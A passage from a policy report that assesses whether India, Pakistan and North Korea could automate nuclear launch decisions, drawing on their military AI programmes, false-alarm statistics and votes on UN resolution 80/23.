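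Soviet-style sensors would also suit North Korea poorly, because they were designed to detect nuclear explosions and South Korea threatens Kim with conventional missiles, which produce no radiation. Even a Hyunmoo-5 striking a bunker would cause a tremor of about magnitude 3 at most, similar to a large mining blast or a small earthquake. A North Korean crew would therefore have to rely mainly on reports from people and on the loss of contact with Pyongyang.

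One option is a system in which sensors trigger a launch, as headline writers imagined in May 2026. Its one real attraction for Kim is that it would not rely on officers whom his enemies could bribe or frighten into holding back after his death. He would still have to trust the engineers who maintained it, because they could disable it or set it off. It could also launch without his order while he was still alive. In a conventional war, bombs falling around Pyongyang might trip the sensors within the first hour, when he might still hope to survive by keeping his nuclear weapons in reserve. Most of Smith and Bernstein's interviewees doubted that such a system would be viable for North Korea, though the study does not rule it out.

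The 2022 clause fits standing orders best, while Article 89 fits authority that passes to a delegate. Kim could combine the two arrangements by delegating authority to the command body in a crisis, with instructions to carry out the plan decided in advance.

### Bluff or working procedure

The automatic clause may be mainly a threat. A parliament with little power passed it, and Davenport notes that the law is unlikely to stop Pyongyang from changing its policy. Since only the threat of retaliation can protect Kim, he could publish the word "automatically" while secretly telling his generals to wait for instructions.

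Kim would want his enemies to know about the clause whether it was a bluff or a real procedure, so the publicity does not show which it is. The drills are better evidence. They suggest that North Korea has at least practised sending and authenticating nuclear orders, but they do not show that anyone has practised retaliating without Kim. A basic standing order would also take very little work to prepare. The main obstacle is that Kim may not trust anyone enough to hold the codes, and outsiders have very little evidence about whether he does.

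The clause could deter an attack even if no one is sure it works. If American planners gave it a one-in-five chance of working, attacking would mean accepting that chance of a nuclear strike on Seoul, Tokyo or an American base. But if they decided to attack anyway, they might launch a larger attack because of this risk, since they would want to destroy the launchers at the same time as the leaders.

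Kim's confidence in the procedure may matter more than his enemies' confidence in it. 38 North's 2022 article warns that if the automatic arrangement looks unlikely to work under the stress of war, it may do little to deter a decapitation strike, and Kim could feel pressure to use his weapons before he loses them. If the clause is a bluff, Kim knows it and would have a stronger reason in a crisis to launch while he is still alive to give the order.

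## North Korea's AI research and its possible military uses

North Korean engineers would have to build any machine that carried out Kim Jong Un's automatic retaliation clause. They have worked on AI since the 1990s, and since 2025 Kim has repeatedly called it a top priority for new weapons. No public source shows that any of this work has reached the nuclear command system.

### Institutions and publications

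Hyuk Kim surveyed North Korean AI in 38 North's *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024). Early projects dealt with civilian problems such as forecasting air pollution and drought. The government set up an Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in 2013 and made it part of a new information ministry in 2021. Kim Il Sung University opened a centre for voice and text recognition in 2014, and many universities have added AI programmes since 2018. In 2020 a company launched two mobile phones that it said could recognise fingerprints, faces and voices. Another company advertises surveillance cameras that use neural networks.

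North Korean researchers publish very little abroad. 38 North's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) searched an international database for about 800 technical terms. It found 161 papers with North Korean authors from 2017 to 2023, out of more than 2.5 million worldwide, which put the country 145th out of 160. Researchers in China co-wrote about 70 of the 161. North Koreans also published with people in at least 11 other countries, including Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United States, but many of those papers had little to do with AI.

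The figure of 161 is inflated because the search terms included common statistical methods, but it also omits papers in North Korean journals, which the database does not cover. The most openly military paper in Hyuk Kim's survey appeared in one of those journals. The follow-up found no sign that the foreign collaborations had direct military uses, but this is weak evidence about work that North Korea publishes only at home or keeps secret.

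In *김정은 시대 북한의 사이버-AI 국가전략*, a Korean-language study of North Korea's cyber and AI strategy, Yoon (2026) argues that the country is deliberately building skills in both fields despite its isolation and scarce resources. Its scholars follow foreign work. The Korea Daily's *North Korea to launch AI education through new university programs* (2025) reports that a state science journal analysed GPT-4, by then a two-year-old American model, in 2025, and that one of the journal's writers claimed the model had passed the Turing test.

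### A battle game, a reactor core and an electric motor

In a 2022 paper, Ri Jong Hyok and Hwang Chol Hyon applied reinforcement learning to a battle game. In this method, a program plays a game many times and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. The score depended on whether the program won, what share of its shells hit the enemy, and what share of the battle it survived. They expected reinforcement learning to run faster than other methods. Hyuk Kim's survey reports no win rate or other measure of how well the program played.

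Hyuk Kim infers from the shells that the game represents a small artillery battle. The paper also cites a Chinese study of air combat by a researcher who works mainly on military simulations, which supports a military reading. The score does not account for civilian deaths, nuclear retaliation or a chance to end the war. A program trained on the game might suggest where to place artillery, but it could not advise on whether to start fighting.

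In the reactor paper, which appeared online in 2021, nuclear scientists at Kim Il Sung University tried to arrange the fuel in a power reactor so that no part of it overheats. Even 30 different fuel assemblies can be arranged in about 2.7 × 10³² ways, far too many to test. They used a genetic algorithm, which scores a batch of arrangements, combines parts of the best ones, makes a few random changes and repeats. They concluded that their version was faster and more effective than the others they compared it with.

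The military connection is indirect. Two of the scientists also study how nuclear fuel changes as it burns, which affects how much plutonium it contains and how suitable that plutonium is for weapons. But the paper models a 1,000-megawatt power reactor, much larger than any reactor North Korea operates.

A 2017 paper by researchers from North Korea, China and the United States presented a control method for electric motors in industrial robots. A motor controller needs data on how the rotor is turning, but the sensor that measures this adds cost and bulk. The method replaced the sensor with a neural network suited to sequences of signals. The same type of motor can also drive machine tools and drones. The collaboration may not have broken sanctions, because the project may have ended before the UN banned scientific cooperation with North Korea in November 2016.

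### Attack drones

In March 2025, state media reported that Kim had watched a test of suicide drones with AI technology (Reuters, *North Korea leader Kim Jong Un touts AI suicide drones, early-warning aircraft*, 2025). Photographs showed drones striking ground targets, including an armoured vehicle (The Washington Times, 2025). The photographs are good evidence that North Korea has attack drones, but they cannot show whether software chose the targets or pilots steered the drones by video.

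Kim attended another drone test in September 2025 and a large exhibition in October 2026. At the exhibition he demanded "absolute superiority" in drone technology, according to *Kim Jong Un urges drone dominance as North Korea fires missiles, rockets* (2026). South Korea's military detected about ten projectiles, including short-range ballistic missiles, which confirms the firing but not any use of AI. Some of the small drones on show seemed to trail a fibre-optic cable, according to Gândul's *Schimbare majoră de strategie la Phenian* (2026), a Romanian news report. Such a cable carries video to a pilot and commands back to the drone, and radio jamming cannot interrupt it. Human pilots may therefore control at least some of the drones by cable, while other armies hope to overcome jamming with AI.

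North Korea also has larger reconnaissance and attack drones. Analysts at CSIS studied satellite images of the Panghyon test site and think the drones may still be prototypes or pre-production models.

### The 600 mm rocket launcher

Kim received 50 new launchers for 600 mm rockets on 18 February 2026 and said the weapon "incorporates AI technology and compound guidance". The rockets are in fact short-range ballistic missiles, and North Korea has used this type in its nuclear command drills. Outsiders could see the launchers in photographs and track the test flights in January and March, but the Institute for the Study of War could not confirm the features Kim claimed.

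State media also described the missile as "self-steered" and immune to outside interference. According to 38 North's *North Korea Tests New Theater Launch Platforms* (2026), this may mean that it relies entirely on inertial guidance, which estimates position from the missile's own movements. Jamming cannot affect inertial guidance, but small errors grow during the flight, and software cannot correct them if no sensor measures them. Over 358 km, the shortest distance that North Korea claimed for the tests, a missile on a 45-degree path flies for about 270 seconds. A sideways velocity error of half a metre a second would put it 135 metres off target.

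A camera or radar in the nose could measure the error, and AI could help it recognise the target. 38 North has seen no sign of either sensor on these missiles. It suggests that the AI might instead be in the launcher's targeting system, or that the claim of AI might be only propaganda. In any case, guidance software would start running after a crew had fired the missile, so it would not affect the decision to launch.

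The 50 launchers can carry 250 missiles. Kristensen and Korda estimate that North Korea had only about 60 warheads in January 2026, so most of the missiles are probably for conventional attacks.

### The early-warning aircraft

The radar aircraft is the best-confirmed item. A satellite photographed it at Pyongyang's airport on 3 March 2025, more than three weeks before state media showed Kim on board. 38 North identified it as a Russian-designed Il-76 transport with a large radar dome, and the dome's triangular marking resembles those on some Chinese aircraft. According to Reuters, state media's claim about AI concerned the drones, though the press often reported the aircraft together with them.

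South Korea's military said it still had to evaluate how useful the aircraft would be, according to Reuters' *North Korea's AI suicide drones need further evaluation, South's military says* (2025). The military's spokesman thought North Korea might have used Russian components and exaggerated what the aircraft could do. He also called one aircraft cumbersome and likely vulnerable to interception. ABC News' *North Korea sent 3,000 more troops to Russia, according to South's assessment* applies these remarks to a drone, but they fit the Il-76 better.

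An airborne radar could still fill a gap, because mountains block much of the view of North Korea's ground radars. Experts consulted by The Washington Times thought better surveillance could stabilise the peninsula more than destabilise it. That is plausible, since a leader who can see that no air raid is coming has less reason to fire first. But one aircraft cannot keep watch all the time, and if it flew for eight hours a day, an attacker could strike during the other 16.

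### The congress plan of February 2026

In February 2026, the Ninth Congress of North Korea's ruling party approved a five-year weapons programme. An official English account in *Democratic Peopleʼs Republic of Korea Special Issue 2026* lists "various AI unmanned attack systems" in the programme, alongside intercontinental missiles, anti-satellite weapons and electronic warfare equipment. The Reuters report carried by Malay Mail (2026) lists AI attack systems and unmanned drones separately, which suggests a broader AI programme than the official English text does. 38 North's *Expert Takes on North Korea’s Ninth Party Congress* (2026) cautions that state media published only a summary of the congress. No weapons were visible in photographs of the closing parade, so outsiders could not compare the plan with displayed equipment.

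### Chips, data and expertise

Gândul considers advanced AI drones unlikely because they need powerful chips, which North Korea would have to smuggle in or import from Russia or China. A chip shortage would make it hard to train a large model, but it is a weaker objection to simple drone guidance. A North Korean company was already selling phones with face recognition in 2020, and recognising a tank in open ground may not need a much better processor.

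North Korean researchers could also rent chips through a cloud service instead of importing them. Hyuk Kim warns that this could undermine sanctions designed to stop physical goods, though he documents no case of North Korea doing it.

Sanctions are even less effective against open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 15 gigabytes, so it would fit on a memory stick and run on one good gaming graphics card. Once one copy had reached Pyongyang, engineers could duplicate it without the internet. There is no public evidence that North Korea's armed forces use such a model.

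Engineers can use transfer learning to adapt an existing model to a new task with much less data than it took to train. A researcher who appears to be the same Ri Jong Hyok published a paper on the method in 2023. In principle, a civilian program that recognises objects from the air could be adapted to recognise South Korean launchers, but this would require pictures of them. Drones and space systems could provide such pictures, but Reuters' *North Korea's new Congress to reset arms goals* (2026) describes North Korea's progress on these systems as mixed.

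North Koreans' best-documented use of AI is to earn money abroad. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) describes a North Korean computer specialist in a remote job interview with an AI company. He copied the conversation's subtitles into a language model, which drafted his answers. About 20 other companies with AI jobs showed interest in him the same day. The details come from one investigator's unpublished notes, but they show how a worker could gain both a salary and access to a company's technology. Some workers also have permission to steal intellectual property. No public source shows that AI technology stolen through such a job has reached North Korea's missile forces.

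China has been the main source of academic help, and one of the motor paper's North Korean authors earned his doctorate there. Russia promised to cooperate on AI in a June 2024 agreement, according to NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI*. In January 2025 a delegation from Kim Il Sung University visited Novosibirsk and discussed a representative office and possible joint research, according to Novosibirsk State University's *Kim Il Sung University Considers Representative Office in Akademgorodok*. None of this establishes that Russia has supplied AI software or chips. North Korean troops' experience of drone warfare in the war against Ukraine is better documented and may be more valuable.

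### Possible uses, from most to least plausible

| Use | Public evidence | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| War-gaming | The 2022 battle-game paper | Realistic data on how the enemy fights |
| Drone guidance | Official claims, photographs of hits, experience in Russia's war | Suitable chips; decoys and disguised targets |
| Image analysis | Papers on object detection and remote sensing | Too few images of the South |
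| Air-defence tracking | Papers on visual tracking; a new radar aircraft | Mountains, old equipment, little radar data |
| Missile warning | No sign of AI use | No known launch-detection satellites; very short flights |
| Launch decisions | No sign of AI use | Kim's wish to keep control |

AI image analysis would be less valuable to North Korea than to a country with hundreds of satellites, because North Korea has few images and enough people to study them. If its sensors deliver 200 images a day, a room of analysts can examine them all. The locations of South Korea's air bases and ports are also known, so North Korea does not need AI to find them.

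Launch decisions come last partly because North Korea does not need AI to automate them. A timer, a few sensors and a stored code could fire a missile. A language model or neural network would mainly add ways for the system to fail.

### Claims of a link to nuclear command

Daily NK's *From drones to nukes North Korea pushes AI military modernization plan* reports, citing an unnamed source, that in 2025 the General Staff told five branches of the armed forces to draft plans for AI-based combat systems. One of the five was the Strategic Force, which operates North Korea's nuclear missiles. The order, as described, was about the remote control of "manned and unmanned multipurpose combat systems" and did not mention nuclear release.

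*North Korea's Risky Bet on Military AI* (2026) describes the party congress as formalizing an AI plan for the same five branches, and warns of inadvertent nuclear war. The weapons list in the official English account doesn't assign AI to any branch, so the article may be relying on Daily NK's report. 38 North also expects North Korea to experiment with "AI-based command structures for strategic forces", but the article cites no evidence for this forecast.

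The official account of the congress praises a "more sophisticated nuclear weapons operation system", which it says lets North Korea choose among responses "according to our judgement and purpose". That passage does not mention AI. Kim has been quick to advertise AI in drones and rockets, and he might deter some attacks by claiming that a machine would retaliate if he were killed. The lack of any claim that Haekpangasoe uses AI is therefore mild evidence that it does not, although he would also have reason to hide any software that his enemies might try to hack.

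## Whether the three states could automate nuclear command

India, Pakistan and North Korea could probably all build a machine that fires a nuclear missile after a set period without contact from the leadership. It would need a clock, a radio receiver and a switch, which engineers have known how to combine for decades. A machine that can reliably tell whether a nuclear attack is under way is much harder to build, and none of the three has shown that it can build one.

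A lost-signal rule depends only on whether a message has arrived in time. A computer can check this almost perfectly, but it cannot determine whether a missing message is due to a leader's death or a broken aerial.

A warning system has to use radar echoes and other signals to infer what is happening hundreds of kilometres away. Existing missile-warning software does part of this with fixed rules. According to Mishra and Reiner, nuclear planners have historically preferred programs whose reasoning they can follow and verify. Fixed rules work well for one missile on an ordinary path, but less well for jamming, decoys or a large conventional attack that nobody foresaw. Machine learning may do better because the program finds its own patterns in examples, but engineers cannot easily check what it has learned.

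### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose a warning computer checks its sensors at regular intervals during a severe crisis, and at each check there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that an attack is under way. It detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in one of every 1,000 checks without an attack. Ten million checks would include 1,000 attacks, of which it would detect 990. The remaining 9,999,000 checks would produce 9,999 false alarms. About 9 per cent of all alarms (990 of 10,989) would therefore indicate a real attack.

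Detecting every attack would barely change this result, which depends mainly on the false alarm rate. Cutting that rate to one in 10,000 checks would raise the figure to about 50 per cent.

A second sensor with the original error rates would help far more, if its errors were independent of the first sensor's. Both would give a false alarm on the same check only once in a million checks. When both reported an attack, it would be real 99 per cent of the time. Requiring both to report an attack would also raise the chance of missing one from 1 to 2 per cent.

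The benefit shrinks quickly if the two sensors share a source of error. In the table, each sensor's false-alarm rate stays at one in 1,000, and only the share of those false alarms with a common cause changes.

| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Chance that an attack is real when both sensors report one |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 1% | 90% |
| 10% | 49% |
| 50% | 16% |
| All | 9% |

Two programs that analyse the same radar data belong near the bottom of the table, as do two headquarters viewing the same merged air picture. Two separate radars rank higher, but the same flock of birds or layer of warm air can cause false readings in both. A radar is best paired with a sensor that works on a different physical principle, such as an infrared satellite, but none of the three states is known to have such a satellite for detecting launches.

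A prior of 1 in 10,000 is also far too high for peacetime. With hourly checks, it would imply an attack about every 14 months. If a state expected one attack a century, the prior for each hourly check would be about 1 in 876,000, and agreement between two fully independent sensors would indicate a real attack only 53 per cent of the time. Leaders could improve the odds by switching the machine on only in a crisis, as the Soviet Union planned to do with Perimeter, but they would then have to recognise the crisis in time.

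### Data, links, hardware, testing and staff

A learning program needs examples of what it should detect, and nobody has recordings of a nuclear missile attack. In the crisis example, a program that always reported "no attack" would be right 99.99 per cent of the time, so a high accuracy score would not show that a program could detect an attack. Engineers can simulate missile paths and use data from test launches. India and Pakistan also have recordings of real attacks from the fighting of May 2025, though only conventional ones. Saima Aman Sial, a contributor to Topychkanov's 2020 volume, points out that using AI in war games raises a related problem, because every theory of how a nuclear war would escalate is untested and there is little to put in the data set.

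The machine's communications also have to survive the attack. Suppose a warning travels from a radar to a control centre, then to a command computer, a transmitter and a launcher. If each of these four links has a 90 per cent chance of surviving, the whole chain has a 66 per cent chance. A broken link would stop this machine from firing but would trigger a lost-signal machine. Combining the two designs would cover more kinds of attack, but a broken aerial could again trigger a launch.

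Secure hardware solves only part of the problem. *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Gowri, 2025) recommends data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. A diode could let radar tracks into a nuclear command computer while preventing secrets from leaving by the same cable, but false tracks could still get in. A digital signature can prove that a track came unaltered from a particular radar, but if a jammer has fooled the radar, the false track will carry a valid signature.

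Testing is the hardest requirement to meet. If a system makes no errors in n independent trials, statisticians can say with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below about 3/n. To show that one sensor gives fewer than one false alarm in 1,000 checks, a state would need 3,000 clean checks, which would take about four months at one an hour. Showing that a pair of sensors gives fewer than one in a million would take 3 million clean checks, or more than 340 years. Checking every second would not help much, since readings taken a second apart mostly repeat each other. To show that it detects 99 per cent of attacks, the system would have to catch about 300 in a row, nearly all of them simulated. Engineers would have to restart the count whenever they retrained the program.

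Finally, the state needs people who know the software well enough to recognize when it is wrong. Keeping one post filled round the clock takes at least 4.2 people on a 40-hour week, before leave and training. A single sensor with the error rate in the example would produce about nine false alarms a year, which might lead staff to ignore it. Ten years without an alarm could instead lead them to trust it too readily. South Asian Voices cites reports that Israeli personnel spent about 20 seconds verifying each target suggested by an AI system called Lavender, which is hardly enough time to investigate one.

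### India's defence AI programme

India has built a set of institutions for military AI. Its Defence AI Council provides strategic guidance, and a Defence AI Project Agency helps the armed forces carry it out. On 17 October 2024 General Anil Chauhan, then chief of defence staff, and the head of DRDO launched a framework for Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI), according to the government website IndiaAI. It has five principles:

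- reliability and robustness
- safety and security
- transparency
- fairness
- privacy

Fairness and privacy matter for face recognition at a base gate but have little bearing on missile warning. The reliability principle could justify strict limits on false alarms, but Gowri finds that India has no enforceable rules for defence AI and no penalties for ignoring the guidance. There is no public evidence that the armed forces have used ETAI to evaluate a nuclear warning system.

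Gowri also describes deliveries of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, so late that some are out of date on arrival. Skilled staff are scarce, and defence and intelligence organisations build their systems separately. Money is short too. Bhattacharjya (2026), in *The future in the present*, reports that the government promised each of the three services about $12 million a year for AI, and that some more funds have followed. The original promise totals less than 2 per cent of the low estimate of China's yearly spending on military AI, which is $2 billion.

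India's army nevertheless has a roadmap for fully integrating AI into its operations by 2027, according to The Tribune's *India AI Summit gives a glimpse of artificial intelligence systems in use*. The products the army exhibited in February 2026 were more modest, including a detector for drowsy drivers, a landslide forecaster and a portable AI computer for places without a network connection.

India's army used an AI system to help choose targets during the fighting of May 2025, and an officer said it was 94 per cent accurate. The system combined live data from drones, radars and satellites with an archive of Pakistani radio emissions, equipment locations and troop movements. South Asian Voices says the archive covered 26 years, while Asia Times says 20. Neither explains what the 94 per cent measures. If it meant that the system detected 94 per cent of real cases and gave a false alarm in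 6 per cent of the others, then under the crisis prior only about one in 640 of its alarms would be real if it were used for nuclear warning. Finding targets is a different task, and people can check a suggested target before they attack it, but old records could still lead the system to suggest places that Pakistani units left years ago.

In October 2026 the Indian AI company Sarvam signed a memorandum of understanding with the headquarters that coordinates India's army, navy and air force. According to Business Standard's *Sarvam to build AI framework for Army, Navy and Air Force* (2026), all three will have access to the same foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks). The work is still at the planning stage and will cover decision support, finding targets and merging data, with people overseeing operational decisions. The agreement also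 covers joint organisations under the headquarters, but the announcement does not show that these include the Strategic Forces Command.

Lieutenant General Harsh Chhibber, who heads the army's information systems, told Bhattacharjya that human commanders keep authority and accountability. He added, "Fully autonomous combat roles and delayering of decision-making is in progress". Removing layers of approval could weaken human control well before a machine made any final decision, though Chhibber was not discussing nuclear weapons.

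### Pakistan's AI centre

Pakistan's air force opened its Centre of Artificial Intelligence and Computing (CENTAIC) on 27 August 2020, according to Radio Pakistan's *Air Chief inaugurates Center of Artificial Intelligence & Computing in Islamabad* (2020). (South Asian Voices wrongly dates it to 2022.) The Pakistani business newspaper Profit reported that one of the centre's original aims was sensor fusion, which merges data from several sensors into one picture. The centre later became part of the air force's technology park, which Second to None's *CENTAIC's Transformation Under PAF NASTP* (2024) describes in promotional terms.

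Pakistan's recent military work on AI is poorly documented. In February 2026 the air force ran an AI-focused exercise called Golden Eagle from a new command centre in Islamabad. The account in CW Pakistan's *PAF Conducts 'Golden Eagle' Exercise Focusing On AI Enabled Operations* (2026) comes from the military.

Indian Defense News' *Turkey Delivers Replacement Next Gen Mobile Mission Control Centres To Pakistan* (2026) makes the most specific claim about CENTAIC, that it worked with Turkey's military on mobile command posts containing AI tools for analysing threats. It says India destroyed two of the posts at Nur Khan in May 2025 and Turkey delivered two replacements in early 2026. The report cites only "agencies" and gets the centre's name wrong, so the claim needs much better evidence. If it is true, the posts were backups for air defence, not for nuclear command. Officers would use them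 after losing their main headquarters, when they would also have fewer ways to check the AI's output.

There is better evidence that AI is used to control access to sensitive sites. Sial, who has visited the Strategic Plans Division several times, writes in Topychkanov's volume that Pakistan's strategic organisations use thumbprints, retina scans and facial recognition for this purpose. An error in these systems could lock out an officer or admit an intruder, but it could not create a false warning of attack.

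Pakistan's civilian computing is growing from a low base. Jadoon (2026), in *PM Inaugurates Sky47 AI Data Centre in Pakistan (8.5MW)*, reports that in July 2026 the prime minister opened an 8.5-megawatt AI data centre in Islamabad, which officials called the country's largest. If each advanced AI chip needed 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, the centre could run about 5,700 of them. That is far more than a program for classifying radar tracks would need, so a shortage of chips would not stop Pakistan from automating that part of its warning system.

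### How the three compare

| | India | Pakistan | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Long-range radars and radar aircraft | Mostly imported radars and radar aircraft | Ground radars with views blocked by mountains; one radar aircraft |
| Computing | The army's isolated AI network; late chip deliveries | An 8.5-megawatt civilian data centre; military computing undisclosed | Sanctions restrict chips, though small models can run on ordinary hardware |
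| AI workforce | Large software industry, but too few skilled staff in defence | An air force centre of undisclosed size | University programmes; few publications abroad |
| Military communications | Linked air-defence networks; radio stations for submarines | Separate nuclear network; details secret | Little known beyond official accounts of drills |
| Evidence of testing | Missile-defence trials; general AI evaluation rules | Air force exercise; 2012 test of a command-support system | Drills in sending and authenticating nuclear orders |

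India is the best placed of the three to build automated warning, mainly because it has more sensors and engineers. But none of the tests in the table measures how often a machine mistakes something harmless for a nuclear attack. Topychkanov warned in 2020 that immature sensors operating so close to an enemy create a high risk of false alarms. More computing power would not give any of the three states an independent sensor.

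The evidence on communications is weak too. According to *Air Chief Marshal Sidhu reveals details of PAF kill chain* (Rehman, 2026), Pakistan's air chief said in May 2026 that his network had stayed "resilient and redundant" during the fighting a year earlier. In the same speech he said that India had been "literally on its knees", so his assessment was hardly neutral. Four days of conventional fighting is also a much easier test for a network than a nuclear attack would be.

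### Whether weaker states would automate sooner

A weak state has good reasons to automate early. It may lose its whole arsenal in one attack, so its leader has more to gain from guaranteed retaliation than a leader with submarines at sea. A timer and a stored code also cost far less than a submarine. In a closed dictatorship, no parliament or newspaper is likely to object that the system is badly tested.

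History offers little support for the claim. The Soviet Union built Perimeter when it had one of the world's two largest arsenals. Weaker states have generally relied on people, as France did during the Cold War when it gave its crews usable weapons. Delegation costs less than automation because the officers are already there, and an officer may notice that contact with commanders was lost because of a broken radio. This record is only suggestive, since a state could have secretly built a simple automatic launch system.

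Automation is worth most to a leader who expects his officers to refuse to retaliate. In the earlier example of a strike on Kim Jong Un, the chance of retaliation with a reliable delegate was already 88 per cent, so a machine that never failed would add only 12 percentage points. It would add 48 points if the delegate would probably refuse.

A leader who distrusts his generals would probably distrust a launch computer as well. He can watch a general, replace him or keep the general's family in the capital, but he cannot read the computer's code himself, so he would have to trust its engineers instead.

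The three states could more plausibly build crude automation than reliable warning systems. A frightened dictator with no submarines could install a rule that triggers a launch when a signal is lost, long before a richer state saw any need for one. Reliable warning requires sensors and years of testing, which favours rich states. The greatest danger would be a weak state that connected a launch system to sensors it had never properly tested.

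### How AI could enter through staff work

A nuclear command system could come to depend on AI without anyone deciding to automate it. Armies adopt general-purpose models to write, translate and summarise documents, and nuclear decisions depend on many documents.

The Indian Army already has tools for this kind of work. Its Ekam platform handles chat and paperwork on the army's own secure network. Another tool, Sama Drishti, answers officers' plain-language questions about operations and intelligence with written assessments and maps. Bhattacharjya reports that Chhibber compared using it to dealing with a "digital staff officer". The army also plans to run about 100 AI agents on isolated networks. These are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

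Suppose that in a future crisis an officer uses such a tool to condense 200 field reports into two pages. A higher headquarters condenses several of these summaries, and the result reaches the national security adviser, who briefs the prime minister. Software has then helped determine which facts the prime minister hears, even though a person approved every document and no machine has any authority over nuclear weapons.

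Repeated summarising could remove important qualifications. If a warning that a report is unconfirmed has an 80 per cent chance of surviving each of four summaries, it has a 41 per cent chance of surviving them all. Human staff drop such warnings too. The wording of a question can also distort the answer. An officer who asks for signs that Pakistan is dispersing its launchers may get a convincing list that omits a report that one suspicious convoy was carrying fuel. Isolating the network helps to keep hackers out but does not prevent either of these errors.

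Shared models could also create false agreement between the services. If the army and the air force used the same Sarvam model to translate an intercepted message, both might get the same mistranslation, and the prime minister would appear to have two independent confirmations. Gowri wants India's defence organisations to stop building AI separately and to share their data and infrastructure. That makes sense for logistics and most intelligence work, but for nuclear warning India would be safer if at least one team worked from the original reports without the shared model.

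Pakistan and North Korea could also adopt AI with little public trace, because an officer could run a downloaded model without a procurement programme for outsiders to notice. There is no public evidence that either country's nuclear staff do this. A rule that only a person may order a launch would not prevent this use, because the model would affect the briefing that person receives rather than who gives the order.

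## What governments and regional experts say about AI in nuclear command

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded that people keep control of nuclear command systems, including any that use AI. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the resolution. North Korea voted against it, and India and Pakistan abstained. India said when explaining its vote that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and it is the only one of the three known to have said this.

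### Resolution 80/23

Resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has four operative paragraphs:

- a demand for "human control and oversight" of nuclear command systems, with or without AI
- a call for nuclear-weapon states to publish policies under which systems containing AI will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons"
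- an appeal for common understandings and confidence-building measures, none of them named
- a decision to put the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's 2026 session

The resolution is not legally binding. Mexico, which proposed it, told the Assembly's disarmament committee that it required no money and no new process, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025). Egypt voted for the text but regretted that it had lost much of its original ambition.

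The call for published policies may not apply to India, Pakistan and North Korea. In UN documents, "nuclear-weapon States" usually means the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. India and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. India and North Korea call themselves nuclear-weapon states, but either could reply that the call concerns other countries.

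The first demand has no such gap. It also covers more than AI, which matters because the simplest automatic launch system would not need AI. RSIS, a graduate school and think tank in Singapore, defines AI in its analysis of the resolution as systems trained on large data sets, rather than systems that follow pre-programmed rules. By that definition, a timer that fires a missile after a day without contact is not AI, so a state could publish a strict policy on AI in nuclear command and still build one.

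The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions and 22 members not voting. North Korea voted against it, as did Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The Assembly also voted that day on two related texts, one on military AI in general and one on autonomous weapons.

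| Resolution | For, against, abstaining | India and Pakistan | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command | 118–9–44 | Abstained | Against |
| AI in the military domain | 167–5–5 | Neither opposed nor abstained | Against |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 164–6–7 | Neither opposed nor abstained | Against |

The military AI resolution that the Netherlands and South Korea presented is mainly a plan for more talks. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, it provides for a three-day informal meeting in Geneva and a written summary for the General Assembly's next session. The United States still objected that it might lead to "a global governance regime", as the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports.

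### Why the three did not vote for it

India gave four reasons for abstaining, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). It said that AI in nuclear command was a complex subject that needed more discussion, that states did not share an understanding of the basic concepts, that AI might improve command systems, and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology.

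India was right that the resolution is one-sided. It mentions benefits of AI only for disarmament, such as checking that states have destroyed their weapons. Non-nuclear states made similar complaints. Australia and Switzerland voted for the resolution but wanted more about AI's possible benefits, and Japan abstained because it thought the text lacked balance. India's abstention suggests that it wants to stay free to use AI in warning and communications, but these shared complaints make the abstention poor evidence of a secret plan to automate.

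According to RSIS, Pakistan objected that the resolution left out nuclear risks from AI outside command systems and ignored differences in how nuclear states manage those systems and disclose information about them. Both objections suit Pakistan's position. It has more to fear from India's conventional forces than from AI in India's nuclear command system, and because it relies on hiding its weapons, it has good reason to resist demands for openness.

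North Korea apparently gave no reason for opposing resolution 80/23. It is not listed among the countries that explained their votes in *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a record kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. Its delegate did speak about other nuclear texts on 30 October, saying that North Korea's right to nuclear weapons "should not be questioned or put on the table of discussion" by any resolution in the committee. North Korea may have opposed resolution 80/23 on the same principle.

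North Korea's votes against all three texts on AI and autonomous weapons may mean that it wants no outside rules on military AI, but they are very little evidence of what it has built. North Korea doesn't vote against every resolution. Only Israel and the United States opposed that day's resolution on preventing an arms race in space. France, the United Kingdom and the United States also voted against resolution 80/23, although all three had already promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. Russia argued that the debate was premature because governments had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" and "human control" meant, and that it belonged mainly among states with nuclear weapons.

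### What each government has promised

India made its commitment in a single spoken sentence on 3 November 2025, when its delegate told the UN General Assembly's First Committee that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans". This fits India's 2003 doctrine, which gives the decision to the Political Council, but the delegate did not describe any safeguard. A few weeks earlier, India had told the same committee that human judgement and oversight were essential in military AI, according to Patil and Rawat's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), published by the Indian think tank ORF.

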